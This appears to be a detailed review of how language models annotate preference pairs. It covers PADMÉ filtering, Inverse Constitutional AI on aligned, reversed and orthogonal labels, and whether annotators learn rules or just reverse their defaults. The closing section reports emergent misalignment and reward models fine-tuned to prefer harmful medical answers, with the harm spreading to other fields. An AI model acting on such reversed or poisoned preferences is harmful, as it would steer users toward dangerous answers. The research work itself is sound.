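Six people, all colleagues of the authors, checked 150 pairs from the first attempt. Three of them judged each pair without seeing its label. Their majority choice matched the label on 110 pairs (73.3%). It matched on 96 of the 114 pairs that passed the first filter (84.2%), and on 88 of the 104 that passed both (84.6%). Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the first filter. The second filter rejected ten pairs, and the majority choice had matched the label on eight of them.

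The improvement was largest where the steering had worked worst:

| Criterion | Match before filtering | Match after both filters | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 90% | 93% | 84% |
| Task resolution | 68% | 78% | 72% |
| Communication clarity | 62% | 81% | 52% |

These figures rest on 50 pairs per criterion, and only 26 clarity pairs survived the filters. The human majority isn't a very firm standard either, since two people judging the same pair agreed 68% of the time on average, and all three agreed on only about half the pairs. Some of the remaining mismatches may therefore be human errors. The check also didn't cover the 230 pairs that came from second and third attempts. The filters had already rejected the cells these pairs belong to at least once, so their labels could easily be less reliable.

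The benchmark's automatic test of task completion gives some independent evidence about the labels. Conversations steered to be better at task resolution scored 0.122 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering for friendliness made almost no difference (0.017), so the friendliness pairs mostly didn't turn into tests of success. Steering for clarity had an effect in between (0.082), probably because an unclear agent sometimes prevents the user from finishing the task. But in 271 of the 329 task-resolution pairs, both conversations got the same score. One failed conversation can still be better than another, but the difference in these pairs was often smaller than the labels might suggest.

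Chang and colleagues then used the 1,000 pairs to test 25 models. Each model gave every conversation a score from 0 to 1 without seeing the other one in the pair. A model was right about a pair if it scored the preferred conversation higher, and ties counted as wrong. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% for Qwen3 4B to 85.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a mean of 70.1%. Friendliness was the easiest criterion (79.5% on average) and clarity the hardest (62.0%). Models were also less accurate at telling ok from good (63.4%) than bad from ok (73.2%).

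If about 15% of the labels disagree with the human majority, an evaluator that always sided with the majority would score about 85%. Claude Opus 5's top score may be close to the most that this dataset can measure, because a model that scored much higher would be agreeing with labels that most people reject.

### Did the filters keep only the easy pairs?

A filter that rejects any pair a model gets wrong will remove bad labels, but it will also remove good labels on pairs that are difficult for models. In the human sample, the two filters rejected 24 of the pairs whose labels people disagreed with (60%) and 22 of the pairs whose labels people agreed with (20%). This is worthwhile if the aim is cleaner labels, but those 22 pairs may be exactly the ones on which models and people differ.

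Chang and colleagues used the human annotators' confidence ratings to check whether filtering had made the task trivial. The annotators had rated each choice as a guess (0), a leaning (1) or certain (2). The average was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after it, and the pairs that the first filter rejected had the same average as the ones it kept. Chang and colleagues conclude that filtering didn't have this effect.

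This shows that the remaining pairs weren't much easier for people, but not whether they were easier for models, which is the main worry when models do the filtering. The sample could also have missed a modest change, since the authors estimate that they could only detect a difference of about 0.20 or more.

The 25 evaluators score between 37% and 85% on the test, but most of that spread comes from ties, so it doesn't settle whether the test is trivial. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the pairs to which a model gave equal scores.

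| Evaluator | Accuracy | Ties | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.6% | 6.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7% | 4.9% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5% | 23.4% | 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 27.4% | 94% |
| Nemotron Lightning 3.5 | 62.4% | 28.6% | 87% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 85% |

When these models gave the two conversations different scores, their ranking usually matched the label, even for the model with the lowest accuracy. Excluding ties makes models with many ties look more accurate, because they probably tied on the hardest pairs. Still, much of the difficulty seems to come from scoring each conversation alone.

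Nemotron Lightning 3.5 is a particularly clear case because it was also the first filter. The team kept a pair only if the model chose the labelled conversation when it saw both side by side, so it had done so for all 1,000 pairs. When it scored the same conversations separately, it got 62.4%. Most preference annotators compare two responses directly, so they would probably find this dataset easier than the published scores suggest. Testing models on the rejected pairs whose labels people supported would measure the filter's effect directly.

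LLMBar's filter has the opposite bias because it discards pairs that models get right. Annotators will tend to score lower on LLMBar's misleading pairs than on ordinary pairs, and higher on PADMÉ.

Filtering with models is even riskier when the labels oppose a model's defaults. Suppose the criterion is rudeness, and the filter model keeps choosing the polite reply because its training favours politeness. The filter would then discard the pairs on which defaults override the criterion, which are the pairs the tester most wants to find. The steering may also fail if the agent refuses to be rude, leaving the two conversations much the same. Chang and colleagues used no criterion of this kind, but suggest trying toxicity and safety next.

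### Checking one pair

A short pair from Findeis and colleagues illustrates what a dataset builder should check. The polite reply to "Can you help me?" is "Of course! How can I assist you?", and the rude one is a grudging agreement to help.

If the polite reply always comes first, an annotator that always answers "A" will score 100% on the original labels and 0% on the reversed ones. Chang and colleagues randomised the order, and the preferred conversation came second in 511 of their 1,000 pairs. With only thirty pairs, random ordering can leave a noticeable imbalance, so it is better to show each pair in both orders. This also shows how often the order changes the answer. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, GPT-4 with a simple prompt chose the same response in both orders 89% of the time.

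**Length.** A builder could remove the difference in length by rewriting the two replies as "Of course, I'd be happy to help. What do you need today?" and "Fine, I suppose I can help. What do you want this time?" Both now have twelve words. Where matching lengths would make the text unnatural, the builder can make the preferred response the longer one in half of the pairs.

Both replies have to be stored with the same question, "Can you help me?" If the rude reply kept its original prompt, the annotator would see the words "rudely and lazily" next to it. The reply can also reveal the prompt. A model asked how somebody would reply rudely might begin with "They might say", and editing the question won't remove those words, so someone has to read the replies.

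The two replies in a pair should differ in only one attribute, which here is politeness. In the original pair, only the polite reply contains a question, so "choose the reply that asks something" gives the same answer as "choose the polite reply". In the rewritten pair, both replies offer help and ask a question, so the question rule no longer works. A builder can try several simple rules like this on the whole dataset, and any rule that matches the labels much more or less than half the time points to a problem.

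The rewritten replies still differ in willingness as well as politeness, and the two are hard to separate in a single pair. It would help to add pairs in which they conflict, such as a courteous refusal and a rude offer of help. The politeness rule favours the refusal, even though the offer is the more willing reply.

A human reviewer should see the two replies without the label and answer "Which reply is more polite?", with an option for "can't tell". Asking which reply is better would measure the reviewer's own preference instead. For an unaligned set, the reviewer should do this check before the builder reverses the labels, and the builder should then confirm that the stored labels are the opposite of the checked ones. Errors in direction are easy to miss. For example, some constitutions generated from the orthogonal set favour blue, although the stated rule favours green.

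Reviewers can read all of a thirty-pair set in a few minutes, but they will have to sample a larger dataset. If they check thirty randomly chosen pairs and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. If they check 200 and find none, it is unlikely to be above 1.5%.

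## What happened when annotators were tested on aligned, unaligned and orthogonal labels?

When the prompt asked only for the better response, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched all thirty labels in the aligned set that Findeis and colleagues built, and none in the unaligned set, where the labels were reversed. When given five short rules that it had worked out from the reversed labels, it matched 84% of those labels on average. In a second experiment, which used reversed human labels, written rules helped GPT-4o a great deal but GPT-3.5-Turbo hardly at all. The rules in both experiments came from the Inverse Constitutional AI algorithm, so the scores with rules depend partly on how well it finds them.

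### How the algorithm finds rules

Constitutional AI starts from written principles and uses a model to produce labels. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the labels and looks for principles that would let a model reproduce them. Findeis and colleagues state the problem as

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\text{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c))\ \text{ s.t. }\ |c| \le n\}$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that model $M$ makes when its prompt contains the constitution $c$. The number of principles, $|c|$, can't exceed $n$. Without that limit, a constitution could describe the winner of every pair separately, which would reproduce the labels but explain nothing. The formula also refers to a particular model, so the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

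The algorithm proposes many rules, scores each one separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones, because there are too many possible lists of rules to search them all. This may miss the best list, since five rules that do well alone can still overlap or conflict.

In the reversed politeness pair, the label favours the grudging offer of help. The researchers give a language model both replies and the label, and it proposes several rules that might explain the choice. They use two prompts because they found it hard to get varied rules from one. The first prompt is neutral. In the second, they tell the model that the selection was meant to find bad samples, and ask for rules that pick out something bad. This pair could produce a rule such as "Select the response that lacks enthusiasm", which appears in one of the published constitutions.

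Thirty pairs produce many near-duplicate rules. The algorithm turns each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar rules by k-means clustering. It then keeps one rule from each group at random, which can leave a poor one. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the algorithm for *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, they got a rule that favoured responses engaging with "the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. They revised the algorithm to prompt for more general rules and keep the one nearest the centre of each group.

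To test the surviving rules, the model then reads each pair without its label and marks which response each rule would select, or that the rule isn't relevant. Comparing these votes with the labels gives each rule a score. Here is an invented example for the thirty reversed pairs.

| Select the response that… | Correct votes | Incorrect votes | Not relevant | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lacks enthusiasm | 10 | 0 | 20 | +10 |
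| is longer | 18 | 12 | 0 | +6 |
| mentions jumping through hoops | 1 | 0 | 29 | +1 |
| is more polite | 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

The algorithm drops the politeness rule because it gets more pairs wrong than right, and the rule about hoops because it is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by net score and keeps the top $n$ (five in these experiments). This ranking favours broad rules. For example, a rule that is right on 20 pairs and wrong on 5 ranks above one that is right on all ten politeness pairs and irrelevant to the others. The top five could also all concern politeness, so the algorithm can cluster the leading rules again and take the best from each group.

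Finally, an annotator receives the five rules and chooses a response from each pair. This is harder than voting on a single rule, because the model has to weigh several rules at once and the list has no instructions for resolving conflicts between them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which Findeis co-wrote, found that across six models and three sets of human preferences, a model that read the whole constitution picked the same response as a simple majority of the rules' votes only 73% of the time. The model's own preferences can decide the remaining cases, which would raise its score on aligned labels and lower it on reversed ones.

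### Scores on the thirty-pair sets

Findeis and colleagues ran the procedure six times on each constructed set, using GPT-3.5-Turbo throughout, and compared the results with five baselines. The first was the default annotator, and the second reversed its choices. In the third, adapted from a data-generation method called PopAlign, the model generated principles of good and bad responses for each pair before choosing, but never saw a label. The last two used PairRM, a small reward model with 400 million parameters, one as published and one trained further ("tuned") on the thirty labelled pairs.

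| Annotator | Uses the labels | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional | yes | 86.7% (73–97%) | 92.2% (83–100%) | 84.4% (73–100%) |
| Default | no | 37.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Reversed default | no | 62.2% | 0% | 100% |
| PopAlign | no | 38.9% | 100% | 0% |
| PairRM | no | 73.3% | 100% | 0% |
| PairRM, tuned | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The brackets give the lowest and highest scores from the six runs. All six used the same thirty pairs, so the range shows how much the constitutions and the model's answers varied, but not how the scores would change with new pairs.

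Only the two annotators that used the labels scored well on every set. PopAlign also writes principles before choosing, but its scores are almost the same as the default annotator's. Without labels to explain, the model presumably wrote down what it already preferred.

On the aligned set, GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the constitution than without it. The default annotator had already matched every label, so any change in its choices would lower the score. With the constitution, the model missed an average of two or three labels out of thirty, because it was following five short sentences instead of using its full judgement.

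The averages on the other two sets, 84% and 87%, don't establish that a typical constitution covered all three underlying rules. An annotator that followed two of the rules perfectly and guessed on the third would get 25 of 30 pairs right on average, or 83%. The constitutions from the best runs, which scored 97% and 100%, almost certainly covered all three. Findeis and colleagues report one score for each set. Separate scores for cats, colours and ice cream would have shown which rules a typical constitution covered.

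The orthogonal set was also not neutral for every annotator. The default annotator's 37.8% could be luck, since thirty coin tosses give eleven heads or fewer about 10% of the time. But PairRM matched 22 of the 30 labels, which guessing would achieve less than 1% of the time, so it probably favoured at least one of cats, green and lemon. The researchers also suggest that PairRM happened to share some of these preferences. Reversing GPT-3.5-Turbo's default choices gives 62% here, so for that model the constitution is 24 points better than the best strategy that ignores the labels, and 49 points better than the default annotator.

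The tuned PairRM scored perfectly, but it was tested on the same pairs it was trained on. A model with 400 million parameters can easily memorise thirty answers, and the researchers warn that its scores probably overstate its performance on new data. The constitutional annotator had the same advantage to a lesser degree. Five short rules can't store thirty answers, but they can target a topic that ten pairs share. For example, one published constitution for the reversed set contains a rule about giving incorrect details of the US capital.

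### Reversing human labels

The second experiment removed this advantage by testing on unseen pairs. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 AlpacaEval pairs, in both the original and reversed direction. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo then each used these constitutions to annotate another 65 pairs.

| Annotator | GPT-4o, original labels | GPT-4o, reversed labels | GPT-3.5-Turbo, original labels | GPT-3.5-Turbo, reversed labels |
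|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 72.6% | 26.9% | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| Constitutional | 68.5% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 39.5% |
| Reversed default | 28.0% | 72.3% | 33.1% | 66.7% |
| PopAlign | 69.1% | 30.2% | 67.2% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o matched about 17 of the 65 reversed labels without a constitution and about 43 with one. Individual runs with a constitution matched between 54% and 72%, so some constitutions helped much more than others. On the original labels, GPT-4o scored four points lower with a constitution. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it relied on the constitution's short list of principles and lost some of its finer judgement. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored slightly higher on the original labels with a constitution, perhaps because its defaults fitted them less well.

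GPT-3.5-Turbo gained only two or three pairs on the reversed labels, which is surprising because it had reached 84% on the reversed constructed set. The researchers conclude that it has limited ability to follow principles that oppose its preferences. That seems right for this dataset but can't be true in general, given the earlier score. The two tasks differed in several ways. In the reversed constructed set, the preferred replies are plainly rude, false or useless, and a short rule can describe them. AlpacaEval covers many kinds of request, and its constitutions include rules such as "Select the response that uses fewer abstract concepts", which are hard to apply to most pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also using rules that another model had written, on pairs that had not been used to write them.

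An annotator that followed the rules at least roughly and guessed where none applied, as instructed in the prompt, should score 50% or more. All six runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below 45%, so it probably fell back on its default preferences when it should have guessed, and perhaps in some cases where a rule did apply.

PairRM did no better. Further training on the reversed labels raised its score from 35.4% to 38.5%, whereas the same kind of training had raised it from 0% to 100% on the constructed set. This suggests that most of the earlier gain was memorisation, although the AlpacaEval labels are also harder to predict.

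These figures are more uncertain than the spread between runs suggests. Findeis and colleagues describe drawing new training and test pairs for each run, but GPT-4o's six default scores on the original labels differ by at most two pairs. Scores on fresh samples of 65 pairs would typically vary more, with a standard deviation of five or six points, so the baseline runs probably shared one test set. A single set of 65 pairs gives a margin of error of about 11 points. GPT-4o's gain of nearly 40 points is far too large to be sampling error, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain of under four points could easily be.

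The researchers repeated the reversed experiment on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, with half for writing constitutions and half for testing.

| Annotator | 65 test pairs | 324 test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, constitutional | 66.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, default | 35.9% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, constitutional | 39.5% | 54.2% |
| PairRM, tuned | 38.5% | 50.0% |

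GPT-4o's gain shrank from 39 points to 28, but with 324 test pairs its score is much more clearly above chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained more than before, but its 54.2% is still close enough to 50% to be explained by guessing. GPT-4o's constitutions didn't improve with five times as many pairs to learn from, possibly because five short rules can hold only a limited amount of information.

A second table in the paper lists the tuned PairRM's score in the 65-pair experiment as 46.6%. No whole number of pairs out of 65 gives that percentage, but 151 out of 324 does, so the score probably comes from a model trained on the small set and tested on the large test set. If so, extra training data raised PairRM's score on the same test by only three or four points.

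### Giving the constitution to other models

Findeis and colleagues gave two Anthropic models the GPT-4o constitution that had done best on the reversed training pairs. Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% agreement to 59%, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku from 37% to 60%. GPT-4o scored 70% with the same rules. The researchers call this promising because it suggests that the constitution wasn't merely fitted to the model that wrote it.

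Both Claude models clearly changed their choices in response to the rules. It is less clear that they did better than chance, because random guessing on 65 pairs would match or beat Opus's score about one time in ten. Haiku's score of 59.65% doesn't correspond to any whole number of pairs out of 65, but it equals 34 out of 57, so Haiku probably gave no usable answer on eight pairs. Counting those as wrong would lower its score to 52%.

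The Claude models also had an easier task than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had to use all six constitutions instead of only the best one. This doesn't explain the whole difference, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's best run reached only 45%.

Some of the loss in transfer may come from the wording of the rules. Clifford and colleagues gave different models the same rule and the same pair of responses. When two models both judged the rule relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 72% of the time. A single model asked the same question twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. So a good part of the disagreement is randomness, but models also interpret the same rule differently. Claude 3 Opus could have scored lower than GPT-4o because it read "lacks depth in analysis" differently, without resisting the rule.

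### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Findeis and colleagues removed or changed one part of the algorithm at a time and ran each version six times.

| Version | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 86.7% | 92.2% | 84.4% | 66.4% |
| No testing or filtering | 51.7% | 69.4% | 31.1% | 40.8% |
| No removal of duplicates | 80.0% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
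| Five pairs in each proposal prompt | 83.3% | 98.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% |

Without testing and filtering, the constitution was a random selection of proposed rules, and agreement on the unaligned set fell from 84.4% to 31.1%, worse than guessing. The drop is consistent with how the algorithm proposes rules. One of its two prompts is written to elicit bad traits whatever the labels are, so on aligned data it will often produce rules that contradict the labels. On reversed data, the neutral prompt may produce rules that credit the rude reply with a good quality. The votes determine which rules fit the labels. Without them, results on the aligned set also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

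The algorithm therefore has to check each explanation the model proposes against the data. On reversed labels, it beat chance with this check and fell below chance without it. The wording of the proposal prompts also mattered, since using only a neutral prompt lowered the unaligned score.

Removing duplicates had smaller effects, and the paper's description of them doesn't match its table. According to the text, keeping duplicates lowers scores on the aligned and unaligned sets and raises them on the orthogonal one. In the table, keeping them lowers the orthogonal score by nearly seven points, raises the aligned score slightly and barely changes the unaligned score. Both the text and the table show that duplicates helped on reversed AlpacaEval. The researchers suggest that repeating a rule may help overcome a strong opposing preference in the model. They also suggest that a few such rules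 could push the model into an "opposite persona" that reverses its choices on pairs the rules don't cover. Neither explanation has much support yet, because the differences are small and the results vary between runs.

Showing the model five labelled pairs at a time gave the best results on the aligned and AlpacaEval sets but lowered the unaligned score by 15 points. Seeing several pairs together should help a model find what they have in common and write more general rules, but the algorithm grouped pairs at random, so a group from the constructed sets would usually mix unrelated subjects such as politeness, travel tips and capital cities.

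The length of the constitution mattered more:

| Rules in the constitution | Average agreement | Range over six runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2% | 43–57% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 63–100% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 73–97% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 70–97% |

The paper's chart of these results labels the data orthogonal, but its table of the same results labels them unaligned. The chart is probably right, because the table's five-rule row is identical to the main orthogonal result, including the lowest and highest runs.

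On the orthogonal set, one perfect rule would decide ten pairs correctly, and guessing on the other twenty would bring the total to about 67%. The actual 52% means that the top-ranked rule was often not a clean version of any of the three, or that the annotator applied it badly. Three rules would be enough only if each captured a different preference. Five allow for a duplicate or a mistake, and going from five to ten adds little. The best number depends on the data. Clifford and colleagues, who worked with more varied human preferences, chose 30 rules after a similar comparison.

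### Conclusions and later work

Findeis and colleagues call the constructed sets a proof of concept and conclude that the constitutions capture useful information about the preferences behind the labels. From the AlpacaEval results, they conclude that GPT-4o can find and follow principles opposed to its own biases, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure shows a gap in capability between the two models. They don't claim that anyone used these principles to produce the human labels, because several quite different constitutions can reproduce the same labels equally well. They consider agreement most informative when the labels are orthogonal or opposed to the model's preferences. They then applied the method to individual Chatbot Arena users and to groups of raters in PRISM.

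PairRM dates from 2023, and the tested versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 date from 2024. No published study appears to have repeated the full three-set design with newer models, although several have built on the algorithm.

Henneking and Beger ran the closest test to this in early 2025. They took 150 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, kept the rejected response in each, and had GPT-4o rewrite it to follow one of five principles from the original Constitutional AI paper. They then labelled the rewritten version as preferred. Using 100 pairs to derive rules and 50 to test them, the original algorithm scored 92% and their two revised versions scored 94% and 93%. Two points on 50 pairs is a difference of one pair, so these results don't show that either revision is better.

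Henneking and Beger didn't reverse the labels, but they included a control that gives some idea of how much the annotator relied on its defaults. They gave it an irrelevant constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, and told it to use no judgement beyond those rules. It should have scored about 50% but got 62.5%. They suspect that the annotator was reluctant to choose harmful responses whatever its instructions. A 92% score on such data therefore partly reflects preferences the annotator already had, and reversed labels would have shown how much.

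Clifford and colleagues tested more recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek v3.1, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, on human labels in their original direction. The algorithm averaged 64.5% on unseen pairs. That average includes older models too, and we can't tell from it whether the newer ones would follow a constitution against their defaults.

In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) changed how the algorithm gathers its rules by having several personas debate each comparison before a model writes them. They tested the method on preferences about creative work. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asked people to rate individual principles from the algorithm and from a rival method, and found no significant difference on six of seven measures. These ratings don't show whether an annotator would follow the principles.

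Findeis and colleagues estimated that rerunning all their experiments on the constructed sets would cost $2.70, so cost is unlikely to have prevented a repeat.

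## Does success on reversed labels show learning, or only reversal?

A high score on an unaligned set shows that something turned the annotator away from its defaults, but not that the annotator learned the rules behind the labels. An annotator that always reversed its default choices would score as well or better. The aligned and orthogonal sets expose some annotators of this kind, but not all. Reversing only some of the rules would be a harder test.

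### Why reversing the labels reverses the score

Suppose the annotator has to choose one response from every pair. Let $c_i$ be its choice on pair $i$, $\ell_i$ the original label and $\bar{\ell}_i$ the reversed label. The choice must match exactly one of the two labels:

$$\mathbf{1}[c_i = \bar{\ell}_i] = 1 - \mathbf{1}[c_i = \ell_i]$$

Averaging over all the pairs gives

$$\text{agreement with reversed labels} = 1 - \text{agreement with original labels}$$

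If an annotator ignores the labels, its agreement rates on the original and reversed labels should add up to 100%. The default GPT-4o annotator, which ignores them, matched 72.6% of the original AlpacaEval labels, so it should match 27.4% of the reversed ones. Findeis and colleagues report 26.9%. The difference is about a third of one pair out of 65, and probably comes from GPT-4o changing a few answers between runs. PairRM gives the same scores every time, and its rates of 64.6% and 35.4% add up to exactly 100%.

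The default annotator's score on an unaligned set therefore adds almost no information to its score on the aligned set, and is mainly useful for catching mistakes. If the two scores add up to much more or less than 100%, the builder may have reversed the labels incorrectly, or the annotator may not be giving a usable answer on every pair. When an annotator declares ties on a share $t$ of pairs and the tester counts them as wrong, the two scores add up to $1 - t$. Qwen3 4B, which scored 36.8% on the PADMÉ conversations with 56.9% ties, would have scored 6.3% on reversed labels.

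*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to response order. If a judge changes its choice when the two responses swap places, it must be right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracies in the two orders sum to 100% on those pairs. The four judges in the paper matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it did. Choices that depend on the order therefore pull agreement towards 50%, whether the labels are aligned or unaligned.

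An annotator that uses the labels can break the identity, so its two scores need not add up to 100%. Suppose it learns once from the original labels and once from the reversed ones, and the tester uses the same pairs both times. If its choice on a pair stays the same, it is right once. If its choice changes with the labels, it is right both times, and if its choice changes against them, it is wrong both times. Adding the two scores and subtracting 100% therefore gives the share of pairs on which its choice changed with the labels, minus the share on which it changed against them.

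| Annotator | Original labels | Reversed labels | Net share that moved with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with a constitution, constructed sets | 92.2% | 84.4% | 77% |
| GPT-4o with a constitution, AlpacaEval | 68.5% | 66.4% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with a constitution, AlpacaEval | 67.4% | 39.5% | 7% |
| PairRM (tuned), AlpacaEval | 69.2% | 38.5% | 8% |

The labels clearly affected GPT-4o's choices. But an annotator could get a net share of 45% without learning any rule about the responses, by keeping all of GPT-4o's default choices for the original labels and flipping them all for the reversed labels.

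### One instruction solves the unaligned set

An annotator can solve the whole unaligned set by always choosing the response it would normally reject. The reversed default annotator does this, and it scored 100% on the constructed set, compared with 84.4% for the constitutional annotator.

The result is much the same on reversed human labels. Where the researchers report only a default score, we can use the identity to calculate the score for reversing it.

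| Model and number of AlpacaEval test pairs | With a constitution | Defaults reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 65 | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o, 324 | 61.5% | 66.2% (calculated) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 65 | 39.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 324 | 54.2% | 54.2% (calculated) |
| Claude 3 Opus, 65 | 58.9% | 75.8% (calculated) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 65 | 59.7% | 63.1% (calculated) |

Reversal did better in every row except one, where the two scores are equal.

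These labels are the majority's choices reversed, so an annotator that learns to "choose the worse response" has found the true explanation of them, and arguably a better one than five rules about logic and detail. But to find it, the annotator only has to notice that the labels are reversed, so a high score can't show that it is able to learn a particular rule from examples.

Findeis and colleagues reply that reversing the defaults works only in special cases like this one. The reversed default annotator scores 0% on the aligned set and 62.2% on the orthogonal set, while the constitutional annotator does well on all three. This is a good argument against an annotator that always reverses, but it doesn't address one that uses the labels to decide whether to reverse. Such an annotator could keep its defaults if they match more than half the labels and otherwise reverse them all. The published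 scores show how it would have done.

| Annotator | Aligned | Unaligned | Orthogonal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with a constitution | 92.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, keeps or reverses all its defaults | 100% | 100% | 62.2% | 87.4% |
| PairRM, keeps or reverses all its defaults | 100% | 100% | 73.3% | 91.1% |

Averaged over the three sets, the keep-or-reverse strategy does as well as the constitutions when it uses GPT-3.5-Turbo's defaults, and better when it uses PairRM's. The evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned particular rules rests only on the orthogonal set, where the constitutions got about seven more pairs right out of thirty than the strategy did. The AlpacaEval experiment has no orthogonal set, and the strategy would have beaten GPT-4o's constitutions there on both the aligned and unaligned labels.

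### The hint about bad samples

One of the algorithm's two prompts for proposing rules also hints at the direction of the labels, because it describes the selected responses as bad samples. This description fits the reversed set but is wrong for the aligned set.

The researchers use both prompts on all three constructed sets and on AlpacaEval with both original and reversed labels, so the hint doesn't reveal which kind of response the labels favour. But it ensures that some candidate rules favour bad responses, and GPT-3.5-Turbo might not have proposed many such rules without it.

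Findeis and colleagues tested this by using only the neutral prompt.

| Dataset and model | Both prompts | Neutral prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| Aligned, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 92.2% | 89.4% |
| Unaligned, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| AlpacaEval reversed, GPT-4o | 66.4% | 65.9% |

The unaligned score fell by 22 points and the aligned score by 3. This matches the paper's appendix, which reports the largest drop on the unaligned set, but not its main text, which reports it on the aligned set. The main text also describes the change as generating only a single principle, so having fewer candidate principles may explain part of the drop.

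Without the hint, the six unaligned runs had a standard deviation of 31 points. Four runs at 83% and two at 22% would produce roughly the same average and spread. The model may have done well in most runs and failed badly in a few, although the paper doesn't give the individual scores. With results this variable, the standard error of the 22-point drop is about 13 points, so chance could explain the drop.

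GPT-4o barely needed the hint on reversed human labels, so the hint probably doesn't explain its success there. The hint may have been unnecessary because the model was stronger or because the data was different.

Later prompts, by contrast, favor the model's default preferences. Clifford and colleagues ask the model what makes one text "superior to another" when it proposes principles, and which response is "better overall" when it applies them. This wording suits human labels in their original direction, the only kind they tested. On reversed labels, the model would be more likely to answer both questions from its defaults. A tester who reused these prompts on an unaligned set could therefore get a low score because of the wording alone.

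### Can a few contrary rules reverse everything else?

Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary rules bring out an "opposite persona" that also reverses the model's other choices, but they didn't test this hypothesis. If it is correct, the constitution works partly like the one-line instruction to choose the worse response.

The published constitutions give some reason to take the reversal explanation seriously. The median constitution for the constructed unaligned set has five rules, which favour minimal empathy, a lack of positive tone, lower expectations of help, casual language and reluctance to assist. None mentions truth. An annotator that followed these rules on the ten politeness pairs and guessed on the other twenty would average 20 out of 30, but the lowest of the six runs scored 22. Such an annotator would score at least 22 about a quarter of the time, so this could be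 luck. It could also mean that rules about rudeness led GPT-3.5-Turbo to choose false answers. The score on the ten truthfulness pairs would help to distinguish these explanations.

The algorithm's own votes would allow a similar test on human labels, because they show which pairs none of the constitution's rules apply to. If GPT-4o guesses on those pairs, as instructed, it should match about 50% of the reversed labels. It should match about 27% if it falls back on its defaults, and about 73% if it has adopted an opposite persona.

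Most of the later evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect now called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect was broad but far from a complete reversal.

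The closest parallel to reversed preference labels is *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, in which Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs of medical answers, one sound and one harmful, with the harmful answer labelled as preferred. Before training, one of these models favoured the sound answer on every test pair. After training, it favoured the harmful answer on 86% of pairs in seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, chose harmful answers on 9.5% of the test pairs overall. So the spread to other fields came mostly from the content of the reversed labels, not from narrow training itself.

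The reversal weakened as the test data became less like the training data. On pairs written for eight open-ended questions, the same model favoured the harmful answer only 17% of the time. The rate ranged from 69% for a question about a husband to 0% for one about historical figures. On the safety part of a standard benchmark, the model's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.3%, still far from reversed. Puri and Prakash conclude that the model seems to have learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

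A small number of examples was not enough either, since the model still favoured the sound answer on 92% of the test pairs after 10 of the 63 training steps, or about 160 pairs. The language models that Puri and Prakash trained on the same 1,000 pairs changed less than the reward models. After training on both responses in each medical pair, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the harmful answer the higher likelihood on 67% of the test pairs, up from 25%. Qwen3-8B did so on only 30%, up from 23%.

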